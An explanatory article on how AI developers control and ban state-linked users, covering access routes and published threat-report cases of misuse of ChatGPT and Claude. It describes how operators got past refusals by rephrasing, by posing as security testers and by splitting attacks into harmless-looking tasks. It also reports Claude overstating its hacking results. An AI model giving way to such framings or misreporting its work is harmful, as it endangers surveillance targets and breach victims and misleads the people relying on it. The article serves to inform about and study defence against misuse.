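# Account bans of state-linked users and what they show about AI developers' control

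## How a developer cuts off a user

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most people who use one don't have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to computers run by the developer or a hosting company, and those computers send back the answers. The company can therefore stop answering, and in an account ban the developer does this by ending a user's or an organisation's access. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have published threat reports describing misuse they found and what they did about it. Some of the users they cut off were state-linked actors, meaning people, contractors or units that a company ties to a government with varying confidence.

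Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company closed a cluster of accounts it linked to Chinese security bodies. Among these bodies was a municipal cyber police unit that had used Claude to monitor public opinion and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Anthropic has largely no such control over how the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) uses Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic cannot see the prompts the Pentagon sends to Claude, and cannot alter the model or shut it down once it is in place. Both findings date from the same two months, and much of the difference between them comes from how each customer accessed the model.

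### What "control" can mean

Residual developer control is the power a developer still has over the uses of its model after a customer has access to it. A developer may have up to three separate abilities: to stop a request from returning anything useful, to end the user's access, and to take back or disable what the user obtained before anyone noticed.

A developer can have one of these without the others. A user in the Chinese cluster asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for what the security services call "control", which includes coercive summonses and close monitoring of movements. Anthropic later closed the account, but anyone who already had the list kept it. Anthropic concedes that in another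 of the linked cases, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

A ban achieves less when the user has already built software. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a phone-interception platform. The finished platform runs on the customer's premises with a local model, so the ban stopped the consultant's design work but not the platform. At that stage a developer can help only indirectly, for example by sharing identifiers with other companies and the authorities, as Anthropic does when an operation extends beyond its service.

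### Where a developer can step in

The first layer of control is training the model to decline certain requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's Safeguards team works on this with the staff who fine-tune the model (adjust its behaviour after the main training run). This layer works without anyone seeing a customer's traffic, and the model keeps the learned behaviour wherever it is deployed, whether in a phone app or on a classified network. The Chinese user got past this layer by rephrasing requests.

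Classifiers are automated filters that score prompts or outputs for prohibited use. Anthropic builds its own from Claude models, and each one checks for a particular kind of harm during the conversation. When a classifier detects that harm, the system can add instructions to the hidden text that steers Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from replying. A classifier has to run where the prompts and outputs pass through, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use it and who gets the results. The developer can use classifiers without keeping the text. Under zero data retention agreements with some business customers, Anthropic stores no prompts or outputs except to meet legal duties or combat misuse. It still keeps the classifier results to enforce its rules.

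Human reviewers need the text, or at least a good summary of it. A single request for a translation or the route of a march can look harmless, and the problem becomes clear only across hundreds of prompts. Anthropic therefore uses software to summarize individual interactions and then search the summaries for account-level patterns. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with normal use and with outside data. An investigation can also start with a tip, as when OpenAI's warning about a returning user led Anthropic to a Kenyan propaganda operation on its own service.

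These measures are based on the developer's usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits, among other things, tracking people without their consent and compiling dossiers on individuals to harass, intimidate or surveil them. Anthropic can write such a rule without seeing any traffic, but it needs evidence from some source to enforce it. The listed penalties range from a warning to throttling, suspension and termination.

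A developer can cut off a user by cancelling the login or API key it issued (an API key is the credential other software uses to send requests). It can do this without reading the user's messages, though its reason for cancelling usually comes from the traffic. The policy also forbids banned users from returning through a new or borrowed account, but this rule will do little to stop people determined enough to hide their identity.

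The developer makes its most important decision before it has to cut anyone off, when it chooses where the model runs. It can operate every layer of the system on its own servers, but on someone else's it has to rely on the training it did beforehand, the contract, and whatever the other party agrees to do on its behalf.

### Barring whole countries

Developers also exclude users by location, before any misuse. Anthropic's terms bar users in certain regions, including China, for legal, regulatory and security reasons. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the bar to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions, wherever the organisation operates. The stated reason is that laws can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless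 of what their staff prefer. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China.

A developer can enforce a regional restriction without reading prompts, but it has to know where a user is and who owns the organisation behind the account, and users can hide both. RTÉ noted that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that companies from restricted regions kept gaining access, for example through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Chinese police unit should never have had an account. Two of the three operations in that cluster used the same exit point of a commercial VPN.

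The regional policy still deters firms that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it lets the developer ban a user without proving what the user was doing. When Anthropic closed sixteen accounts that it tied to Iranian security agencies, it cited this policy alongside its rules on surveillance. The policy does not restrict the developer's home government, which is in a supported region and is often a customer.

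### How a government reaches a model

A government office can open an ordinary account on the developer's standard terms, through the public app, a subscription or the API. It can also use a cloud service that runs other companies' models, such as Bedrock from Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Foundry from Microsoft. Or it can get a dedicated deployment, a copy of the model run for that customer alone in an environment separate from the public service, in some cases on a classified network.

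A banned user can also download a model with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further. The developer then has no account to close and no traffic to inspect. Oversight can be lighter even when a cloud company hosts such a model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it, but exempts the open-weight models.

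### One request on three routes

Suppose an interior ministry official wants dossiers on the organisers of a protest march, covering their employers, home towns and the people they know. The official sends Claude the same request through each of the three routes in which a company or agency runs the model for the user.

| Route | Who sees the request | Who or what could refuse it | Who could end access |
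|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Anthropic | The model; Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic |
| Cloud host | The host, to the extent that it stores or reviews traffic | The model; the host's filters, if any | The host |
| Dedicated deployment | The agency and its contractors | The model; the agency's own staff | The agency or its contractor |

When an official uses an ordinary account to request dossiers on people, every layer of control can apply. The request breaches the usage policy, the model may decline, and a classifier may intervene. Because Anthropic retains inputs and outputs on its consumer plans, investigators can also review the official's earlier requests. The filters work the same way whatever the official's nationality. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, and Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic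 then worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for its mission, so the developer could loosen the limits as well as impose them. An official who splits the job into innocent-looking requests may still get the dossiers, and would then probably be banned weeks or months later, too late to protect the people in them.

If the official uses the model through a cloud host, Anthropic's usage policy still applies, since it expressly covers customers who come through cloud providers. But Anthropic does not see the requests. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS makes a full copy of the developer's model inside accounts that AWS staff own and operate. Developers cannot enter those accounts, so they have no access to logs, prompts or outputs. AWS may run automated checks for abuse, ask a customer to explain its use, and suspend a customer that breaks the terms or does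 not reply.

How much AWS could find out depends on the model. AWS stores no traffic from older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. With the stronger Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it normally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. According to AWS's *Data retention*, they do this because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. A developer that cannot review traffic itself can therefore still require the host to do so.

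InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. AWS now labels the setting "legacy" and states that it does not share customers' content with developers. What a developer can see through a cloud host therefore depends on commercial terms, which in this case changed within months.

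Similarly, OpenAI does not get the prompts that customers send to the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts. Microsoft's filters check the prompts in real time, and if its systems detect signs of abuse, they may select a sample for review, first by software and then, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. Customers can apply to have storage and human review switched off, and a ministry with secrecy rules would have reason to do so. Even then, automated checks may continue, and Microsoft can throttle or suspend an account based on them.

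Anthropic's newest scheme, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, favours the customer further by keeping the data for detecting misuse in cloud storage the customer controls. It is due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. When the automated checks flag something, the customer gets the alert and nobody at Anthropic reads it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This is sensible for a bank worried about a rogue employee. But if an interior ministry qualified for the scheme, an alert that somebody was compiling dossiers on protesters would go to the ministry itself.

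On a dedicated deployment, the request may not break the rules. Anthropic has negotiated looser terms with selected agencies since 2024, when its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) lists what the company weighs before it agrees to one, including the agency's legal authorities, independent and democratic oversight, and willingness to keep talking to Anthropic. Domestic surveillance is still prohibited. Dossiers on people who marched in the official's own capital would therefore violate the contract, but dossiers on marchers abroad could perhaps pass as foreign intelligence.

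Either way, Anthropic might never know. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy is "a purely contractual limit" on the Pentagon's systems, and that the company has no technical means to enforce it there. That leaves the model's training and the agency's own lawyers and superiors to keep the official from getting the dossiers. If Anthropic later changed its mind, the installed copy would stay the same, because developers do not patch these models the way they patch ordinary software. They train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test it before anyone uses it. Anthropic could decline to supply the next version, but the official would still have the current one.

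Some dedicated deployments may work differently. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a deployment that runs only in the cloud, lets OpenAI run its own safety systems as it sees fit, and keeps OpenAI staff with security clearances "in the loop". If this holds in practice, the official's request would pass through filters OpenAI chose, and an OpenAI employee might learn of it. OpenAI published this description while defending the deal against critics, and it does not specify whether the cleared employees could refuse a particular request or only raise it with the customer.

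## OpenAI's bans of state-linked ChatGPT accounts

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft jointly announced OpenAI's first closures of accounts used by government hackers. The accounts belonged to five hacking groups that Microsoft tied to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

### The first five groups

Microsoft identified the groups behind the accounts. Its security researchers track more than 300 hostile groups, including 160 state actors, by their digital identities and attack infrastructure. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the researchers collected activity from infrastructure they already knew and passed it to OpenAI, which looked for abuse on its own service. The attribution therefore relied on Microsoft's tracking, much of it older than ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not have to infer users' identities from their prompts.

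Several of the groups wanted help with phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into opening a malicious file or giving up a password.

| Group | Microsoft's attribution | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea; drafting likely phishing text; reading up on known software flaws |
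| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, with an assessed connection to the Revolutionary Guards | Phishing emails, one of them aimed at prominent feminists; code to avoid detection |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Scripts; research on companies and security tools; likely phishing text |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; questions about intelligence agencies; fixing code |

A search engine or a junior programmer could have done much of what these accounts used ChatGPT for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gives such hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools already offered. Microsoft had seen no significant attack that used the models it was monitoring. It described one case in which the model refused a request, when Salmon Typhoon asked for help with code that looked malicious.

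If the models added little, the groups lost little when OpenAI closed their accounts. Neither company published the number of accounts or said whether the groups regained access.

By October 2024, some of the users OpenAI had caught were closer to an attack, according to its report *Influence and cyber operations* (2024). An Iranian group known as STORM-0817 had asked ChatGPT to debug Android spyware that could copy a phone's contacts, call logs, location and files. It was also testing a tool for collecting data from Instagram, apparently on an Iranian journalist critical of the government. CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reports tie to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, asked for the default passwords of industrial control equipment. OpenAI again judged that its models had given these groups nothing they could not have found elsewhere. That judgement covered GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and does not show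 what hackers can do with models released since.

### From five groups to more than forty networks

The next report, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (30 May 2024), dealt with propaganda. A covert influence operation tries to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI had disrupted five in three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by a company in Israel. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and fix simple code. Some carelessly posted the models' refusal messages on their own websites and social media.

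By October 2024 OpenAI had counted more than 20 disrupted operations and networks since the start of the year, and by October 2025 its running total was over 40. The totals count networks, each with one or more accounts, rather than governments. The October 2024 report included a gambling spam scheme and a hoaxer, probably in the United States, who posed as a Russian troll. Later reports added romance scams run from Cambodia.

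How OpenAI found these users matters more to the question of control than how many it found. Seven of the eleven cases in its October 2024 report began with an outside lead. OpenAI learned of all three hacking groups from what it called a credible source. Reporting by Meta led it to a Russian marketing operation, reporting by Microsoft to an Iranian operation, and researchers at Clemson University to a set of accounts in Rwanda. OpenAI found the other four cases itself, which were commenting, spam and abusive-reporting schemes with no established tie to a state. Judging by this sample, a government hacker who used ChatGPT discreetly and whom no security company was already following had a fair chance of going unnoticed.

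The same report contains OpenAI's best evidence that a ban can disrupt an operation. A network that OpenAI named A2Z, and thought might be a commercial venture, praised the government of Azerbaijan. It used the models at almost every step, from inventing personas to reading other people's posts and drafting replies. After OpenAI banned it in early June 2024, the roughly 150 social media accounts that investigators had identified stopped posting for weeks. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their new posts looked AI-generated, though not by one of OpenAI's models. The Rwandan users, who wrote partisan posts before their country's election, responded to their ban by opening new accounts, which OpenAI had to ban as well.

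In February 2025 OpenAI reported on users from China who had apparently worked on a surveillance operation and written anti-American articles in Spanish. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that they had used, or tried to use, another American laboratory's models as well as OpenAI's. By that autumn OpenAI had also found Chinese government entities asking ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for an "early warning" system to track the travel of people the authorities classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

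### A political consultancy in Israel

The Israeli company in the May 2024 report was STOIC, which manages political campaigns. Its staff used ChatGPT to write comments and articles for fake activists, mostly on themes related to the war in Gaza. Depending on the audience, the posts accused pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities of promoting terrorism, attacked Qatar's investments, or praised Israel's Histadrut trade union federation. In early May the operation turned to India's elections, and OpenAI stopped that activity within 24 hours.

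OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024) reports that the models refused to supply personal information about Israelis who had commented on the Histadrut but still wrote the operation's posts. The operation had already gotten around social media bans by acquiring new fake accounts when companies disabled some of its old ones.

OpenAI named STOIC but no client, and it did not attribute the work to the Israeli state. On OpenAI's evidence, STOIC is a commercial actor that spread pro-government messages. The case shows that OpenAI has enforced its rules against a company in a country friendly to the United States. OpenAI said in its May 2024 announcement that it had disrupted the activity but not the company.

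### A campaign against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister soon afterwards. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user's six-part plan included negative comments from fake accounts, complaints sent to Japanese politicians by people posing as foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger over American tariffs to distract from relations with China.

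ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user paused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report, which described the campaign as under way and kept five of the six themes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) concludes that the operation went ahead without its model. The account stayed open after the refusal, and OpenAI did not say when it banned the user.

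OpenAI said only that the account was "linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". Most of the published evidence is the user's own writing. Besides the Takaichi report, the user had ChatGPT edit regular updates on what the police called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad, and investigators could check parts of these against the public internet. An unusual Japanese hashtag, meaning roughly "right-wing symbiont", appeared in small numbers on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv from late October, as the status report claimed. The user also described a website that published private details of more than 20 dissidents. Its name matched the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda network. Meta had attributed that network in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

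This is stronger evidence than language or working hours, because the user knew details of real operations. It does not prove that everything in the updates is true, since officials writing to their superiors have reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove many of the claims.

If the updates are roughly right, ChatGPT was a minor tool in a large operation. One update described 300 operators in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The tactics included posting a fake obituary and gravestone for a living dissident, and impersonating American immigration officials to warn another dissident that their statements had broken the law. According to a monthly report, the province's teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. None of the anti-Takaichi posts it found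 online appeared to have come from its models.

The campaign reached almost nobody. Its YouTube videos had at most four views, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, which probably hurt the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did. The harassment of dissidents was more serious. The user said that some of them had posted less or given up, and OpenAI found in November 2025 that X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, which OpenAI's ban did not restore.

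### Data centres and tariffs

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of banned accounts that probably originated in China. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on users in China.

The operators of the account cluster that OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon" used ChatGPT to write comments posing as ordinary Americans who blamed AI data centres for their electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about rising prices in a grid operator's auctions. Likely fake accounts on X then posted the material beside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI assessed that the operators probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments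 as clients. They uploaded a report on how to build believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts in case Facebook closed some.

Operators in the other cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons against American trade policy, with instructions to draw President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. They used the vocabulary of China's public security system when asking for risk assessments of protests and of crowd movements in Shanghai. One called the accounts it ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. OpenAI inferred from this that the cluster was probably supporting the Communist Party's interests, but it could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

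The models refused some requests and fulfilled others. They would not write personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident better known as Teacher Li, whom the police user in the Takaichi case also described harassing. When the "Tech and Tariffs" operators asked the model to outline a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media, it gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it. The same operators still used the model to generate large batches of comments, some of which repeated antisemitic tropes.

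Most of the posts drew little or no reaction, and OpenAI found no sign that the claims had spread beyond X. It did not report whether the operators continued after the ban. OpenAI noted the irony of Chinese propagandists using an American model to attack American AI, and said it could not determine why they had not used a Chinese one.

OpenAI had a stake in this case because it depends on new data centres and some of the fake accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had leaked. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from its models, so OpenAI tied them to the "Tech and Tariffs" cluster through their interactions and shared behaviour on X. The screenshots make coordination plausible, but they do not show how much of the American opposition to data centres is foreign. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting a legitimate debate.

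### The International Burke Institute

In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, OpenAI traced the social media promotion of the International Burke Institute to a group of ChatGPT users who were very probably in Russia. The institute presented itself as an expert community with a street address in Israel, and its website promoted a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries.

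These users wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs, and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic traces of their origin. They were less careful with the institute's website, where an article called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", probably because a machine translator had left the Russian word for a traffic light in place. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found the originals of 34 elsewhere on the internet. One piece on migration bore the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. The site also listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. In *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

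This is good evidence that the operators spoke Russian and deceived people, but weaker evidence of a Russian state operation. OpenAI named no agency or contractor. Some traces suggested that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

OpenAI did not report any refusals by its models. They wrote promotional posts, replies to Substack writers, and German-language posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the European Union. One operator made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, which generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers. The articles and country reports on the website did not come from ChatGPT. A ban could therefore stop the operators from using these accounts to write promotional text, but they kept the website and the Telegram channels. OpenAI published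 nothing about what the operators did next.

### Measuring impact

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). A Category One operation stays on a single platform and attracts no real audience. A Category Two operation is usually active on several platforms but still attracts no real audience. In Category Three, the material reaches real communities on several platforms, and in Category Four, the mainstream media carry it.

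None of the five operations in May 2024 scored above Two. The Burke Institute scored at the low end of Three, and the data-centre and tariff activity scored One. Two operations in the February 2026 report reached the low end of Four by placing articles on news sites. One defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The other published articles in African media under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", an academic who does not seem to exist. The user behind the Godsin articles also seemed to be using Google's Gemini, so losing ChatGPT would not have left that person without a model.

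On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced its first Category Five influence operation. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a front organisation called the Social Research Center, which hired local people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one of these events. After a Polish news report, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

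The operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. These reports helped expose the operators, but they are unreliable because OpenAI could not corroborate everything in them and the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. The politicians' public statements are stronger evidence for the rating than the operators' boasts.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI disclosed the same day had placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets under seven invented bylines. The articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026 and had already reached readers by the time of the ban. OpenAI thought the operation looked like a for-hire campaign but could not identify who ran it.

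The Breakout Scale reasonably measures how far an operation has spread, but not how much the AI model contributed, and OpenAI has evidence that the contribution can be small. In one case, a user tied to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on different accounts. One tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. Banning the ChatGPT user would not have removed either account's audience.

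A low score also does not mean that the ban worked, because most of these operations were already failing to attract readers when OpenAI found them. Assessing a ban's effect requires knowing how the operation performed afterwards, and the reports contain very little about that, except for A2Z. OpenAI has not used a comparable scale for hacking groups. It has judged whether the model gave them something they could not get elsewhere, which provides more information about the model than about the victims.

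### "Democratic AI"

In February 2024, OpenAI presented its bans as routine action against a handful of malicious actors so that everyone else could keep using the service. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI's statement of 21 February 2025 accompanying that month's report, gave the bans a political purpose. It linked the work to "building democratic AI", which it said included preventing authoritarian regimes from using AI tools.

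OpenAI went further in its June 2026 report, defining democratic AI as AI shaped by democratic principles and governed by common-sense rules. It wrote that its mission required stopping authoritarian regimes and their proxies from using AI to coerce critics, surveil communities or interfere covertly in democratic societies, and it warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". The Burke Institute report two months later dropped this language, even though its subject was Russian propaganda, so OpenAI does not always use it to explain a ban.

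The phrase fairly describes many of the users OpenAI has caught, such as police harassing exiles and hackers writing spyware. But it is a poor guide to OpenAI's rule, because the usage policy prohibits conduct, whoever is responsible. STOIC was a company in a parliamentary democracy, and OpenAI banned it for running fake activist personas. Users in China and Russia had no right to an account at all, whatever they typed.

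The phrase also does not cover surveillance or covert propaganda by a democratic government. OpenAI's threat reports have been about accounts on its own service, and its agreement with the Pentagon is separate.

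## State hacking campaigns run through Claude

The government hackers that OpenAI and Microsoft cut off in 2024 mostly asked a chatbot for research, translation and scripts. By September 2025 a group that Anthropic ties to the Chinese state was using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic calls it GTG-1002, one of the numbered "Generative Threat Groups" it has observed misusing its models. In September 2026 Anthropic described a Russian-linked group, GTG-20006, that had used AI at every stage of its spying. A ban sets hackers back more when they rely on a model this heavily, but they can also steal more before the developer bans them.

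### The Chinese campaign

GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can write code and run commands on a computer. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. Most of the hacking tools were free programs that security testers routinely use.

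The operators got around Claude's safety training by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms testing defences, and by giving it tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

A human operator started each campaign by entering a target. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A human then approved the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tested where they worked, searched databases and sorted the contents by their intelligence value. A human approved which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, getting into a network took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of the operator's. Copying and sorting a database took Claude another two to six hours, and the operator at most twenty minutes.

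The group targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It based the estimate on the speed and volume of the requests. At the peak, Claude received thousands, often several per second, which no human could have typed. Claude also took in far more data than it put out as text, which suggests that it was sifting stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

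Anthropic's full report applies the percentage to tactical work, but its shorter summary applies it to the whole campaign. Anthropic can see only what passes through Claude, so it had little basis for counting the hours people spent choosing targets, building the framework or checking results. Checking probably took a lot of work, because Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have credentials that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery.

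### Ten days of bans

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, when the sustained activity set off its detection systems. By then the operators had kept up their cover story long enough to launch the attacks. Anthropic has not published when the campaign began. Claude kept track of some campaigns over several days, but part of that time may have come after Anthropic began investigating.

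Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the operation's extent, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. During that time the group could have kept working through any account Anthropic had not yet found. In Anthropic's examples, Claude took three to ten hours in total to complete a break-in and a database theft, so even a short delay could matter.

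Some of the damage no longer depended on Claude. In the database example, Claude had created a new user account on the victim's system so the group could get back in. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to victims' systems for longer-term spying.

Anthropic disclosed the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. The next day it corrected its summary, which had said the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second.

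### Doubts about the evidence

The news article *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* reported immediate scepticism about the announcement. Outsiders could check little of it, because Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, the internet addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can search for in their own records. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence" but did not publish its evidence.

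Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. A report about a dangerous hacking campaign advertises how capable the model is, and Anthropic ended this one by urging security teams to use AI for defence. But it also disclosed that its safeguards had failed for a time and that its model had made things up, which a company writing pure advertising would probably have left out.

MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, describes the group more cautiously as a "likely China nexus" actor. Its entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent support.

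Anthropic staff members Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later reported in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the group had entered one victim's cloud systems through a flaw in a public web server, and that Claude had packed up tens of thousands of internal records before a human directed the download. They did not name the victim or explain the link to China.

Anthropic has since weakened one possible argument for the attribution. In 2025 it called GTG-1002 well resourced and professionally coordinated, which traditionally points to a state. But in its September 2026 report, it wrote that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an attack, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a skilled team.

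The evidence that somebody used Claude for these attacks is much stronger than the public evidence that China's government was responsible. Anthropic had direct records of the requests, and it could ban the accounts for hacking without knowing who employed the hackers.

### The Russian-linked campaign

Outsiders can check more of the case against GTG-20006. Anthropic found that one operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz", and it judged the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. It said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Russia's embassy in Washington did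 not immediately reply when asked about the case.

Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, pointed out that Anthropic published technical indicators this time. Microsoft (2026) had already investigated part of the same activity, an attack on hotel Wi-Fi networks, and attributed it to a branch of Midnight Blizzard because of similarities in the techniques and choice of victims. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, so the two investigations were not fully separate. But Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, could observe the attacks from the victims' side.

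Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The group had already taken a great deal by the time Anthropic disrupted it.

| Victim | What the group obtained |
|---|---|
| At least two makers of drone components | The contents of company mailboxes |
| The developer of a drone vision system | A complete software development kit, from which the group worked out the design, the suppliers and details of an unannounced product |
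| At least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute | Email records |
| A government technology authority in North Africa | More than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies |
| At least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi | The ability to redirect guests' internet traffic and send them malicious software |

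The group also took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations in Russian and Ukrainian, in an operation that targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

Neither company has published when the group first used Claude or when the bans took place. Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted operations to February 2026 and the attacks on hotel and similar networks to early May. It described the intrusions as ongoing when it published its findings on 31 July. Anthropic's report, published on 10 September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

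Going by these dates, the group may have used Claude for months. But Microsoft did not name the AI models involved, so the February operations may have relied on a different one. Still, the group spent several days just taking apart the drone software, and it used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. This looks more like a long campaign than one that Anthropic caught in its first week.

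AI also helped the group stay hidden. Security companies usually slow hackers down by learning to recognise their malicious software, which forces the hackers to write something new. GTG-20006 had AI agents test its programs against security products, then change and rebuild any that were detected until the products no longer recognised them. The human operators mostly stepped in to adjust the agents' instructions.

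According to Anthropic, a human made each targeting decision for this group, unlike in GTG-1002. Human control did not make the campaign less harmful. Anthropic noted that several of the most serious break-ins in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

### Students in Changsha

The September report also describes GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as computing undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic called their work a sustained espionage operation but did not name any agency behind it.

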